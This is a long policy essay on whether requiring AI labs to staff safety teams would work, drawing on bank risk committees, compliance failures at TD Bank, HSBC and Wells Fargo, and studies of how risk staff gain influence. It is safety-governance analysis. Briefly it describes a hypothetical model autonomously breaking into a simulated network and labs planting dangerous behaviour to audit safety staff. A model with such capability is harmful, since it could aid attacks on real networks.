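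The pattern also held in the crisis. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Banks with stronger risk management had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these crisis effects because the comparison could not account for hidden differences between banks.

The obvious hidden difference between banks is their attitude to risk. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful CRO and avoid dangerous loans, so the bank would have been safe even with a weaker CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks adjusted their controls to fit their risks, those that suffered most in the crisis should have strengthened their risk management most. Instead, their risk management remained weaker than other banks' for years,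 which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change and affects both its controls and its investments.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a new board could still cut risk and promote the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A change in attitudes at one bank shouldn't affect what its peers did. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk, so the researchers concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole result. The method isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size also have similar customers and regulators, which could affect their risk in other ways.

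It is also unclear which part of the index matters. In the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were linked mainly to a more experienced and active risk committee, while higher profits were linked to a better-paid CRO. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither the CRO's relative pay nor the quality of the committee was significantly linked to tail risk on its own. A law that required AI labs to copy just one feature, such as high pay for the head of safety, would have little evidence to support it.

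It is also unclear what powerful risk officers did to make their banks safer. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft reported that banks with strong risk management held fewer of the mortgage securities that caused the crisis and traded fewer derivatives. Either result would have been good evidence that risk officers changed decisions, but in the later version neither was statistically significant once the researchers accounted more fully for bank size.

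Keys and colleagues (2009) measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. If the five earned $20 million in all, for example, a risk manager on $4 million would have a share of 20%. Ellul and Yerramilli report that the study found lower default rates on mortgages issued by lenders with more powerful risk managers. Default rates are a more direct measure of real safety work than share prices, because they depend partly on which borrowers a lender accepts. But the risk managers may not have caused the lower default rates, since a careful lender might both pay its risk manager well and choose its borrowers well.

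A regulator could build a similar index for AI labs from facts that are easy to disclose, such as the head of safety's rank and relative pay, whom they report to, and how often a board committee meets. The index would be most informative if a lab's score had no consequences. If a high score earned a lab lighter regulation, the lab could promote its head of safety and schedule extra meetings without changing how it makes decisions.

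### Why chosen and required committees differ

The Cleveland and Dodd-Frank evidence covers banks that had to create a risk office, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly studied banks that chose how strong to make theirs. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of bank in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, using data on large banks from 2003 to 2018. They treated any risk committee set up before 2010 as voluntary and any later one as a response to the law.

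Banks that added a committee after the law showed no reduction in risk. Banks that had already chosen to have one showed lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Where more of the committee's members had expertise in risk, these banks also had fewer troubled loans and earned more for the risk they took. More expertise on the committees added after the law brought no such benefit.

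Even voluntary committees did not clearly help in the crisis. Among 61 large banks, the 24 that had a risk committee in 2006 were no safer in 2007 and 2008 than the others, and expertise on the committee made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with active, experienced committees had lower tail risk in the same two years. The studies measured committees differently and covered few banks, so the crisis results deserve less weight than the longer comparisons. Hines and Peters (2015), cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, studied financial firms that formed risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and found the effect largely symbolic.

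In 2017, Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 of the committees and concluded that the committees actively monitored management rather than just approving its proposals. The chairs spoke directly with the CRO between meetings. None wanted to hand the work back to the board's audit committee if the law changed, even at banks that had created the committee because of Dodd-Frank. This is some evidence that people can make good use of a structure the law imposed on them.

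The chairs were describing their own work, and the researchers had ties to the industry. In an earlier draft, the same team (Ye, Williamson and colleagues) disclosed that one of them chaired a bank's board and another consulted for financial institutions. Asked to rate how often their committee disagreed with management over risk policy, from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs gave an average answer of 1.7. That could mean that problems were resolved early or that the committees rarely objected.

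The committees' chairs also estimated that regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections and required stress tests, took up about half of each meeting. Paperwork may have similarly held back the diversity staff at federal contractors in Kalev and colleagues' study.

The banks that had to add a risk committee gained little, and the reason is what matters most for AI labs. In 2006, the banks with risk committees tended to be large and complex, and to have less capital to absorb losses. A simple bank that lends to local businesses can judge most of its risk from its ordinary accounts, so many of the banks that lacked a committee may not have needed one.

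That explanation probably doesn't apply to AI. A lab with three safety researchers may be training models as dangerous as those of a lab with two hundred, so a required safety team would have more to find there than a risk committee would at a cautious local bank. But the lab's managers have shown how little they want safety staff, and they would decide what the new hires could see and whether to act on their findings. A strong record at a lab that chose to build a large safety team is therefore weak evidence of what a team of that size would achieve at a lab forced to hire one.

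Dodd-Frank required one risk officer and a small committee of part-time directors, who had little time left after dealing with the regulator. A 10% staffing ratio could ease that shortage of time, because it would give a large lab several hundred safety staff, enough to handle the paperwork and still test models. But it would also make other employees more likely to assume that someone had already checked for problems.

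## What large compliance departments did and did not prevent

Unlike Dodd-Frank, some laws have led banks to hire thousands of compliance staff. HSBC had about 7,200 by 2015. If a large compliance staff were enough to change what a company does, the effect should be visible at these banks.

### Where the duty comes from

Much of the compliance hiring at American banks stems from the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires every bank to run a program against money laundering. The program must have internal controls, a named person in charge of daily compliance, staff training, independent audits and continuing checks on customers. Software flags suspicious transactions, analysts review the alerts, and the bank reports to the Treasury any transactions that still look suspicious. Investment advisers have a lighter duty. Since 2004, those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)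 have had to appoint a chief compliance officer, adopt written policies and review them every year. Neither law sets a minimum number of staff.

Other companies build compliance departments partly to limit their punishment. Under federal sentencing guidelines in force since 1991, an effective compliance program takes three points off a convicted company's culpability score. Lowering a score from five to two reduces the fine range from 1–2 times a base amount to 0.4–0.8 times, so a fine of $100–200 million would fall to $40–80 million. But the US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the nearly 5,000 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received the three-point reduction.

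The bigger reward comes earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. They may settle through a deferred-prosecution agreement, under which they drop the case after a few years if the company reforms. Companies in that position often hire many compliance staff.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program. The charges, in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), describe a program that looked adequate on paper, with written policies and a compliance officer who had the right credentials. But the bank also had what executives called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. It spent less on its American program in 2021 than in 2018,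 while its profits rose about 26%.

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, also penalized the bank. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that TD Bank had knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers. The two executives in charge of the program listed keeping to the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. (The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.)

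The bank's executives were warned repeatedly. Regulators fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 over an earlier failure to report suspicious activity, and told it to set up a process for adding new monitoring rules. In 2020 the bank's own auditors found it still had no such process. Three outside consultants identified weaknesses between 2018 and 2021. In 2019 the head of the global program wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the American budget stayed roughly flat.

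The staff shortage did damage. In 2016 the head of the unit that investigated alerts reported being short more than a dozen full-time employees, a tiny number for a bank with about 27,000 people, but recommended waiting to hire. By 2018 the program had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. For long periods, one employee handled the thousands of requests a year to close suspicious retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts the bank had already decided to close.

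The team that received reports from branches was so overloaded that in 2020 it told some branches to stop reporting certain customers unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. One of those customers was a network that moved about $470 million through the bank. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity.

More analysts could not have fixed the worst gap, because they could only review alerts from the monitoring software, which did not cover domestic electronic transfers, most checks and several other kinds of transaction. Together, these made up 92% of all transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. Compliance employees proposed covering some of them in 2012, 2019 and 2020, but their superiors turned them down or did nothing.

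Even when the bank added monitoring, the monitoring could be useless. In 2020 the bank applied two existing rules to payments made through Zelle, a popular payment service. The rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so customers could hardly ever trigger them. In 2021 compliance executives told the regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

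### HSBC after its settlement

In December 2012, HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle charges that it had let drug money through from Mexico and broken American sanctions. According to the settlement documents, its American bank had already increased its full-time anti-money-laundering staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012. It spent $244 million on this work in 2011, roughly nine times as much as in 2009. Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, monitored the whole company's progress under the five-year agreement.

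Cherkasky found early on that HSBC had made some progress but had "much work to be done", according to the South China Morning Post's *US monitor says HSBC's anti-money laundering fixes leave*. According to i-law, a legal news service, the next report found that managers in the American investment bank had obstructed an internal review of how well the unit checked its customers, making the final audit more favorable to the business. One manager shouted at a compliance officer for wasting his time. HSBC cut some bonuses, and the Justice Department's summary of the report led to expectations that a senior executive would leave, according to American Banker's *HSBC's Culture Still Deficient Two Years On, Monitor Says*.

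American Banker's *HSBC Hasn't Adhered to Terms of U.S. Prosecution Agreement* reported that a later review found "commendable progress", but that Cherkasky still could not certify that the bank could detect violations. The agreement ended in December 2017 and prosecutors dropped the charges. Four years later, the British financial regulator fined HSBC £64 million for weak transaction monitoring in its British business between 2010 and 2018, a period that includes the entire monitorship.

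The extra staff may still have stopped a great deal of money laundering. Outsiders can't easily judge, because the monitor's full reports are secret. An appeals court reversed a district judge's order to release one of them, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Second Circuit Finds That HSBC Monitor’s Reports Need Not Be Publicly Disclosed* (2017). The public summaries do show that a tenfold increase in staff did not make managers cooperate. The obstruction came to light because a monitor from outside the bank was there to report it.

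### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Employees in Wells Fargo's retail bank were under heavy pressure to sell more products every year, and some opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Compliance and risk staff could see the problem. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for this and similar conduct between January 2011 and March 2016. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the board's independent directors, shows that many people inside the bank had connected the misconduct to the sales goals.

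Lawyers who advised on the dismissals recognized sales pressure as a root cause from about 2011. A project team led by human resources studied the problem and in 2012 recommended that the retail bank stop raising its sales goals. The retail bank lowered them slightly for 2013 and put more effort into training and monitoring. Also in 2012, the chief risk officer asked in an email whether the goals led employees to sell things that were "not really in customers best interests". He could raise concerns with the chief executive and the board, but he had no power to order the retail bank to change. When a regional manager confided in the chief risk officer, the head of the retail bank told her to stop.

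The risk staff misjudged the problem too. One senior risk executive knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year and thought the number low for a bank of that size. In February 2015 the bank lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium, and three months later Los Angeles sued the bank. The directors say they learned the total number of dismissals only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016. The bank announced that month that it would end its sales goals.

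Wells Fargo had a large risk staff. Its board approved large increases in funding for the central risk department starting in 2014, and in 2016 the bank transferred 4,100 risk employees to it from the business units. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. The bank increased its monitoring between 2012 and 2016, but it also eased its sales goals, so the figures can't show which caused the rise.

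The directors were investigating a bank they oversaw, so they may have criticized executives more harshly than the board, though the emails and dates in their account are harder to dispute. The head of the retail bank declined to be interviewed. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* covers later scrutiny of the directors' account.

### How prosecutors judge a program

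American prosecutors have often had to decide whether a compliance department is real. They use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which is organized around three questions. It sets no minimum number of staff and provides no formula for weighing the answers.

| Question | Evidence prosecutors ask for | A failure from the cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Is the program well designed? | An up-to-date assessment of the company's risks; usable policies; training suited to each job; a confidential way to report misconduct; checks on business partners and acquisitions | TD Bank's rules for Zelle could hardly ever produce an alert |
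| Does it have the resources and power to work? | Seniority and experience of the staff; access to data and the board; refused requests for money or people; deals stopped or changed after staff objected; effects on pay and discipline | Wells Fargo's chief risk officer could only try to persuade the retail bank |
| Does it work in practice? | Results of tests and audits; how the company investigates misconduct; its analysis of root causes; what it changed afterward | Wells Fargo dismissed about 1,000 people a year and kept the sales goals |

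The request for a list of deals that the company stopped or changed comes close to testing whether safety work is real, and a regulator could ask an AI lab for a similar list of releases. A list of refused requests for resources would be just as useful, because it would have exposed TD Bank's limits on its compliance budget and OpenAI's refusals to give its Superalignment team more chips. A lab could pad the list of releases with trivial changes, so the regulator would need to check it against launch plans and emails.

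The test already applies to AI companies in a limited way. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the nine-page memo calls for rigorous controls and for companies to find and fix problems quickly, but the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors apply the guidance when they suspect a crime, and a lab could release a badly tested model without committing one.

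The threat behind the test has also weakened. In October 2026 the head of the department's Criminal Division urged boards and executives to approve ample resources for compliance (Appel, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*, 2026). That same week the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the Trump administration had dropped or reversed (Jaeger, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*, 2026). The department has moved away from outside monitors as well. Under a policy announced in March, it will not impose one on companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully (Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). If HSBC had done so under that policy, it would have had no monitor, and its managers' obstruction of their auditors might have gone unnoticed.

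### What the research has found

Most companies don't know whether their compliance programs work. Hui Chen, who had advised the Justice Department on judging such programs, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argued in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018) that companies tend to measure activity instead of effect. A typical measure is the share of employees who have completed a training course, which can reach 100% even if nobody learned anything. In a survey they cited, 70% of companies tried to measure whether their program was effective, but only a third of those were confident they were using the right measures.

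For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes contacted the misconduct hotlines of nearly 250 companies and found that about a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line. Those companies could still have truthfully told a regulator that they had a hotline. An inspector could test an AI lab in a similar way by reporting an invented danger through the lab's official channel and timing the response.

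Counts of internal reports can also mislead because a high count may be a good sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Many reports may mean that employees trust the system, so a manager who tries to reduce the number could make things worse. The study shows an association, and companies with trusting employees probably differ in other ways.

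Evidence on whether programs reduce misconduct is mixed. A 2002 study of large American companies by McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers found no sign that ethics compliance programs reduced violations of workplace safety law. More recent work on finance uses changes in the rules to get closer to cause and effect:

- Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied a change that cut the rules-and-ethics portion of the exam for investment advisers. Among advisers at the same firm in the same place and year, those who had taken the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.
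- Charoenwong and colleagues (2024) studied brokerage firms that had to strengthen their internal controls. The firms spent more on technology, and complaints and misconduct fell modestly. Profits fell too, especially at small firms.
- An earlier study by Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) followed medium-sized investment advisers whose supervision passed from the SEC to state regulators. Client complaints rose by 30–40% of their usual rate compared with advisers who stayed under the SEC, and rose more where the state regulator had fewer resources.

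The advisers in the last study also stopped being subject to the federal rule that requires a chief compliance officer, which might explain part of the increase. But the link between the increase and the regulator's resources suggests that weaker supervision was at least partly responsible. None of the three studies tests the effect of simply employing more compliance staff.

### The cases nobody hears about

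Defenders of compliance departments can reasonably reply to these scandals that when a department prevents a crime, there is usually nothing to report, while its failures end up in court documents. Suppose 90 banks have large compliance departments and 10 have small ones, and nine of the first group and three of the second have a scandal. Three quarters of the scandals happen at banks with large departments, so anyone who studied only those 12 cases would conclude that large departments don't help, even though a bank with a small department is three times as likely to have a scandal (30% against 10%).

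The sentencing figures have the same problem. Companies with effective programs may be missing from the 5,000 that courts sentenced because they rarely commit crimes or because they persuade prosecutors not to charge them.

The TD Bank case offers some evidence that controls at other banks prevented laundering there. The leader of the largest laundering network tried many institutions and chose TD Bank for most of the money because its controls were by far the most permissive. In another scheme, criminals deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. TD Bank's compliance executives acknowledged in 2019 that other banks had tightened their rules and driven those customers to TD Bank. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD Bank accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

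So compliance work at the other banks had an effect, though part of that effect was to move the crime elsewhere. That is a reason for a minimum that binds every firm. If only the careful AI labs refuse dangerous requests, people who want help with a cyberattack can go to the least careful one.

The defense can't excuse every failure, because a useless department could use it as easily as a good one. A company can help distinguish the two by testing its controls. A bank can send invented suspicious payments through its system, or review a random sample of transactions that produced no alert. TD Bank was supposed to do a version of the second test, but between 2018 and 2022 it did so for only one of about 40 monitoring rules. AI labs can run such tests more easily than banks, since they can plant a dangerous behavior in a model and see whether their safety staff find it. They would still learn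 little about dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

### When more staff helped

Extra compliance staff helped most when trained people had a queue of work and the authority to finish it. TD Bank cleared its backlog of alerts in 2020, largely by hiring more full-time employees and paying for overtime. But as investigators worked through the alerts, they found more customers to drop. Requests to close accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019, and the small team handling closures fell behind, so the extra hiring had moved the delay from reviewing alerts to closing accounts.

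Staff hired in a hurry were less useful. TD Bank's employees complained that contractors brought in for the backlog did "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent work" that created more confusion. Banks under orders from a regulator often add contractors quickly, according to American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles*. Two consultants told the magazine that official reviews of staffing sometimes look at a bank's assets and ignore how many transactions and alerts it handles. A safety staffing ratio has a similar flaw, because it ignores how many models a lab releases. At TD Bank, the number of alerts kept rising in 2022 while compliance staffing fell below its 2020 level.

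Hiring more compliance staff mostly adds paperwork when their tools miss the danger or the business can ignore their findings. HSBC's managers could resist a much larger compliance department, and Wells Fargo's managers could keep their sales goals while thousands of risk staff recorded the results.

TD Bank is still the best argument for a legal minimum on compliance spending. Its executives knew for years that the compliance program was short of money and took credit for keeping it that way. They nearly doubled its staff within six months once the government was investigating, so they could have hired much sooner. A minimum close to what other banks spent would have prevented the underfunding, and the extra staff would probably have closed many criminals' accounts months earlier. The bank would also have had to spend some of the money on better software to catch the transactions that its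 existing software ignored.

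## How risk and safety staff come to influence decisions

Compliance staff at TD Bank and Wells Fargo often knew what was wrong but couldn't get the business to act. A higher rank might have helped, but rank alone doesn't explain why managers listen to some risk staff and ignore others. The best evidence on this question comes from researchers who spent years inside organizations and saw people with similar formal powers get very different results.

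### Two British banks

Hall, Mikes and Millo followed the risk managers at two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo, for five years (*How do risk managers become influential?*, 2015). On paper, the two risk groups had the same influence. In practice, Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialty, according to *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), a shorter account for business readers.

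Hall and colleagues attribute risk staff's influence to personal ties with decision makers and to what they call toolmaking, which means putting risk expertise into a form other people can use, such as a report or a planning template. Saxon's risk managers kept looking for issues inside and outside the bank where they had something to add, then built tools such as a quarterly risk report. They kept control of the design but included business managers' ideas and made sure non-specialists could understand the findings. Anglo's risk managers did only some of this well.

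*Do they look to you?* (2013), a summary of the same research, describes how one risk group won over its users. It gave divisional managers early drafts of its templates for scenario planning, in which a bank plans for several possible futures. The managers discussed the drafts with their senior staff, suggested changes and could see their influence in the final version. A manager who has helped write a template will find it harder to dismiss the results.

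A working paper that seems to come from the same project followed a risk manager at an unnamed British bank for about a decade. According to CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists*, the manager started as a "box-ticker" and later sent 10,000 booklets around the bank explaining how the department saw risk. The bank's chief risk director also introduced scenario planning and an early warning system. Top management used these tools in quarterly reviews of division heads' performance, and the system helped the bank plan during the credit crisis.

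The quarterly review probably mattered more than the booklets, because a division head can leave a booklet unread but has to answer a warning raised in a performance review. The researchers concluded that a tool has to serve something top executives already care about, and that the people who built it have to be present to interpret it. An AI lab could do the same by putting the safety team's test results on the agenda of every launch review and having the person who ran the tests there to explain them.

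Evidence from two banks can't show how often tools determine whether risk staff gain influence. Saxon's executives may already have wanted to hear from their risk managers, which would have made them more receptive to any tool. The research also measures only influence, and an influential risk group can still give bad advice.

### Models or judgment

For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes surveyed a larger group of fifteen big international banks and conducted more than fifty interviews between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crisis became apparent. She found two attitudes among the banks' chief risk officers. Quantitative enthusiasts believed that better data and models would let banks manage more and more kinds of risk by numbers. Quantitative skeptics also used models, but treated the results as signs of a trend and thought experienced managers could overrule them.

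Mikes found that chief risk officers (CROs) could be influential even at banks that had done less modeling. She gave each bank one point for every modeling project it had completed, out of twelve, and half a point for every model it was overhauling. She also assessed how involved each CRO was in strategy, such as whether they examined planned mergers or took part in board-level decisions. Eight CROs stood out for their involvement, but only four of them worked at banks with high modeling scores. Another bank had advanced models, but its CRO was comparatively uninvolved.

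The four influential enthusiasts had persuaded their banks to judge each business by its profit relative to the risk it took. The four skeptics relied on long experience of what could go wrong and on frequent trips into what one called the "bowels of the organization". One of the eight chief risk officers was pivotal in a bank's decision to enter the Chinese market.

Rank may still have mattered, because the eight CROs reported directly to the chief executive or had access to the board. The study therefore doesn't show that a junior risk officer with good judgment would have done as well. Mikes also relied largely on the CROs' own accounts, and a CRO can attend important meetings without changing any decisions.

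Several chief risk officers (CROs) worried that their departments relied too heavily on regulation for their authority. Some had found that large compliance projects created bureaucracy that interfered with managing risk. At the banks where compliance took up most of the CRO's attention, the CRO had less say in strategy. A staffing law could put a head of safety in the same position by guaranteeing them a department but requiring a lot of paperwork to show that the lab complies.

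Some evaluators at AI labs prefer benchmarks with fixed pass marks, while others prefer to read what a model did and use their judgment. A benchmark can run overnight on every new version of a model, but it won't find a danger that nobody thought to write a question about.

### Inspectors who collected the waste

The clearest comparison of safety staff with equal powers comes from *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015), which studied two groups at an American university with more than 500 labs. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. Both groups were highly trained and helped scientists get the internal licenses they needed. The head of each group chaired the committee that approved experiments.

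Huising compared the two groups in the 71 labs that used both kinds of material, where the same scientists had to deal with both groups. She shadowed the staff five days a week for four months, returned regularly for almost two years, and conducted 61 formal interviews.

The biosafety officers focused on expert work. They reviewed research plans and read leading journals to keep up with the science, but left waste collection, equipment checks and emergency cleanups to contractors, other university staff and the labs. They visited each lab about once a year, by appointment, and dealt almost only with one designated contact. The health physicists did menial work as well as expert work. They delivered supplies, took away radioactive waste, and checked floors and sinks for contamination. They visited unannounced at least once every two weeks.

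After a federal environmental inspection in 1999, the university tried to make its academic departments responsible for everyday compliance. It wanted the biosafety officers and health physicists to write down what they knew so that managers could take over much of the work, and both groups quietly refused. Scientists then began complaining to managers about the biosafety officers, who lost control over how they did their jobs. The same scientists complained about the health physicists only among themselves, and the health physicists kept their independence.

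Huising argues that the routine visits gave the health physicists relational authority, the ability to get people to follow instructions voluntarily. The health physicists knew how each lab worked from day to day, while the biosafety officers knew mainly what scientists had written down. The scientists also came to depend on the health physicists.

The study shows who kept their authority, but not which materials the scientists handled more safely. The university's records showed no serious problem with either group before the change. An inspector can also avoid complaints by being lenient. The health physicists sometimes gave in to the scientists, but they also disciplined them, and an inspector's friendliness doesn't affect a Geiger counter's readings.

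Huising's study contains one of the better arguments for a staffing ratio, because this kind of influence takes a lot of people. Visiting more than 100 labs every two weeks means at least 2,600 visits a year. An AI lab with three safety researchers can't send one to every product team's weekly meeting, but a lab with several hundred could. The larger lab would also have to persuade them to do dull work, such as repairing the software that runs routine tests or sorting reports of misuse, when many would rather write papers.

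### Ally, threat or obstacle

*Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014), which drew on fieldwork in trucking, manufacturing and scientific research, found that people in the same organization can see the same regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle. Their view depended on their expertise, how much freedom they had at work, and how often they met the regulator.

Gray and Silbey suggest that these views affect how likely people are to comply, though they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. They studied regulators, whereas safety staff in an AI lab are colleagues, but engineers may well sort them in the same way. A product manager who talks to the safety team every week might see it as an ally and report a strange result early. A new engineer who knows the team only through a compulsory form might see it as a threat and leave the result off the form. A star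 researcher with plenty of computing power might see it as an obstacle and run an experiment without telling anyone.

An outsider who interviewed only the product manager would conclude that the safety team had plenty of influence. Gray and Silbey argue that earlier compliance researchers made a similar mistake by mostly observing dealings between regulators and managers and treating the firm as if everyone in it held the same view.

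### From hire to changed decision

These studies and the bank cases suggest that safety staff need five things for their work to change decisions, and that each can fail in a different way.

1. **Access to information.** Safety staff have to see the model itself and know how the lab plans to use it. They fail here if they get only documents, as the biosafety officers mostly did, or if their tools miss most of the activity, as TD Bank's did.
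2. **Presence before the decision.** They have to speak while managers can still change course cheaply. A safety review that starts after the lab has announced a launch date is usually too late.
3. **A tool or test that others rely on.** A manager can treat a verbal warning as one person's opinion. It is harder to wave away a test that the product team helped to design, unless only the safety team understands it or newer models have made it obsolete.
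4. **An ally with authority.** Unless safety staff have the formal power to stop a release, they need someone who does. The ally may leave, or may have a bonus that depends on the launch.
5. **A record when managers refuse advice.** This rarely saves the decision at hand, but it makes an executive give a reason that the board can read later. It does little good if nobody acts on it. TD Bank's auditors and consultants recorded weaknesses for years.

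Suppose the first four conditions each hold 80% of the time, independently of each other. Only 41% of the safety team's findings would change a decision (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a lab doubled its safety staff and they found 20 serious problems a year instead of 10, about eight would lead to a change instead of four. Raising each figure from 80% to 95% would also result in about eight changes, with no new staff. In practice, the four conditions tend to hold or fail together, since a powerful ally can also get the team better access and a place in the meeting. Executives also have limited attention for findings, so doubling the staff might not double the number of changed decisions.

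### Two weeks before a release

Suppose that two weeks before a model's release, a safety researcher finds that the model can break into a simulated company network without human help. It succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts, while the lab's previous model succeeded once.

The researcher could find this only because the lab had provided the finished model with the same software tools customers would get. An earlier version without those tools might have succeeded twice, which would have raised little concern.

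A safety researcher who normally attends the launch meeting can raise a new result there the next morning. Otherwise, the researcher has to ask one manager to approach another, and may get twenty minutes with the people deciding on the release four days before it happens, after the sales team has promised the model to customers.

The product lead will probably object that the simulated network was too easy. The argument should be short if the lab had agreed months earlier that more than five successes would require new safeguards, but it could take up most of the remaining time if the researcher wrote the test last week. The head of security would be a useful ally, because executives already trust that person to tell a realistic break-in from an artificial one.

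The researcher also needs a specific proposal. Canceling the release would cost the company the most and is the easiest request to refuse. A researcher who knows the product well might instead suggest releasing the model on schedule without the tools it used in the break-ins, or offering it only to fifty vetted customers while engineers build a monitor. Either proposal would change the decision, and an executive could agree to it in one meeting.

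Suppose the executive refuses both because there is no sign that real attackers could use the model this way. The researcher writes a half-page note recording the test result, the proposed safeguards, the executive's name and the reason for refusing. Three weeks after the release, the lab catches a customer trying this kind of attack. The researcher can now point to the recorded reason and ask for a new decision. Without the note, people may remember only that someone on the safety team had been a bit worried.

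Extra staff would have helped most by finding the problem sooner. With enough people to test every major version during training, the lab might have known about it two months before the release, when it could have added a safeguard with little trouble.

### Closeness and capture

The researcher in this example does better by working closely with the product team. But staff who depend on a team's goodwill may withhold unwelcome findings or gradually adopt the team's goals, which is usually called capture.

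*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) examines risk staff at two banks and adds interviews from five others. Staff at Fraser Bank kept extending their measurements to new kinds of risk, even after internal crises cast doubt on their methods. Goethebank's staff used scenarios and expert opinion for dangers they couldn't measure. Mikes found that skeptics of measurement, like those at Goethebank, deliberately blurred the line between themselves and the business to influence it. Enthusiasts, like those at Fraser, were better at building a distinct and independent department but seemed to have less to offer on strategic dangers that couldn't be measured.

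Risk staff can also use their influence to pursue the wrong goal. The enthusiasts in Mikes's study gained a say in strategy by measuring profit relative to risk. Pernell and colleagues blame the same measure for drawing American banks into riskier derivatives. A safety team could make a similar mistake if it used a popular test that rewards models for refusing obviously harmful requests, and product teams then treated a high score as permission to release.

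Keeping risk staff at a distance from the people they oversee also causes problems, as the biosafety officers found. Risk staff can be in frequent contact with those people and still challenge them. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, draw on seven case studies to argue that risk staff can uncover dangers by asking intrusive questions.

Huising's health physicists suggest that safety staff can get some of the benefits of both independence and close contact with the people they oversee. They were constantly in the labs, but they belonged to a central university group and didn't work for the scientists they inspected. They gained influence without giving up that independence. Independence wasn't the source of their influence, though, since the biosafety officers were just as independent on paper and didn't gain the same influence.

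An AI lab could copy this arrangement by having safety researchers sit with a product team and run its routine tests, while someone outside that team decides their pay and promotion. It could also move them to a different team every year or two, before they become too attached. But nurses' experience in one hospital unit didn't help them in another, so safety researchers would probably also take a while to become useful again after each move.

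## Reporting lines, power to stop work and protection from dismissal

Safety staff are more independent of a product team if someone outside it decides their pay. But they may still need the team's money to run their tests, or have no way to reach the board. Independence has several parts, and a lab can have some of them without the others:

- Who appoints safety staff, assesses their work, sets their pay and can dismiss them?
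- Who sets their budget, including their share of computing power?
- Can the head of safety speak to the board without going through the chief executive?
- Do safety staff have stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a training run, a release or a product?
- What protects a member of staff who objects?

A lab of 5,000 people could meet a 10% safety staffing ratio with 500 who all report to the head of product.

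### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could use it.

The first line is the people who run the work and manage its everyday risks. At an AI lab, these are the researchers and product managers, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise those people and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks how well everyone else manages risk.

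Suppose a lab is about to release a model. The research lead tests it for dangerous abilities, and the risk team asks whether the tests were hard enough. Later, the internal auditors find that managers ignored the risk team's questions in six of the lab's last ten releases. The auditors tell the board, which can replace the chief executive.

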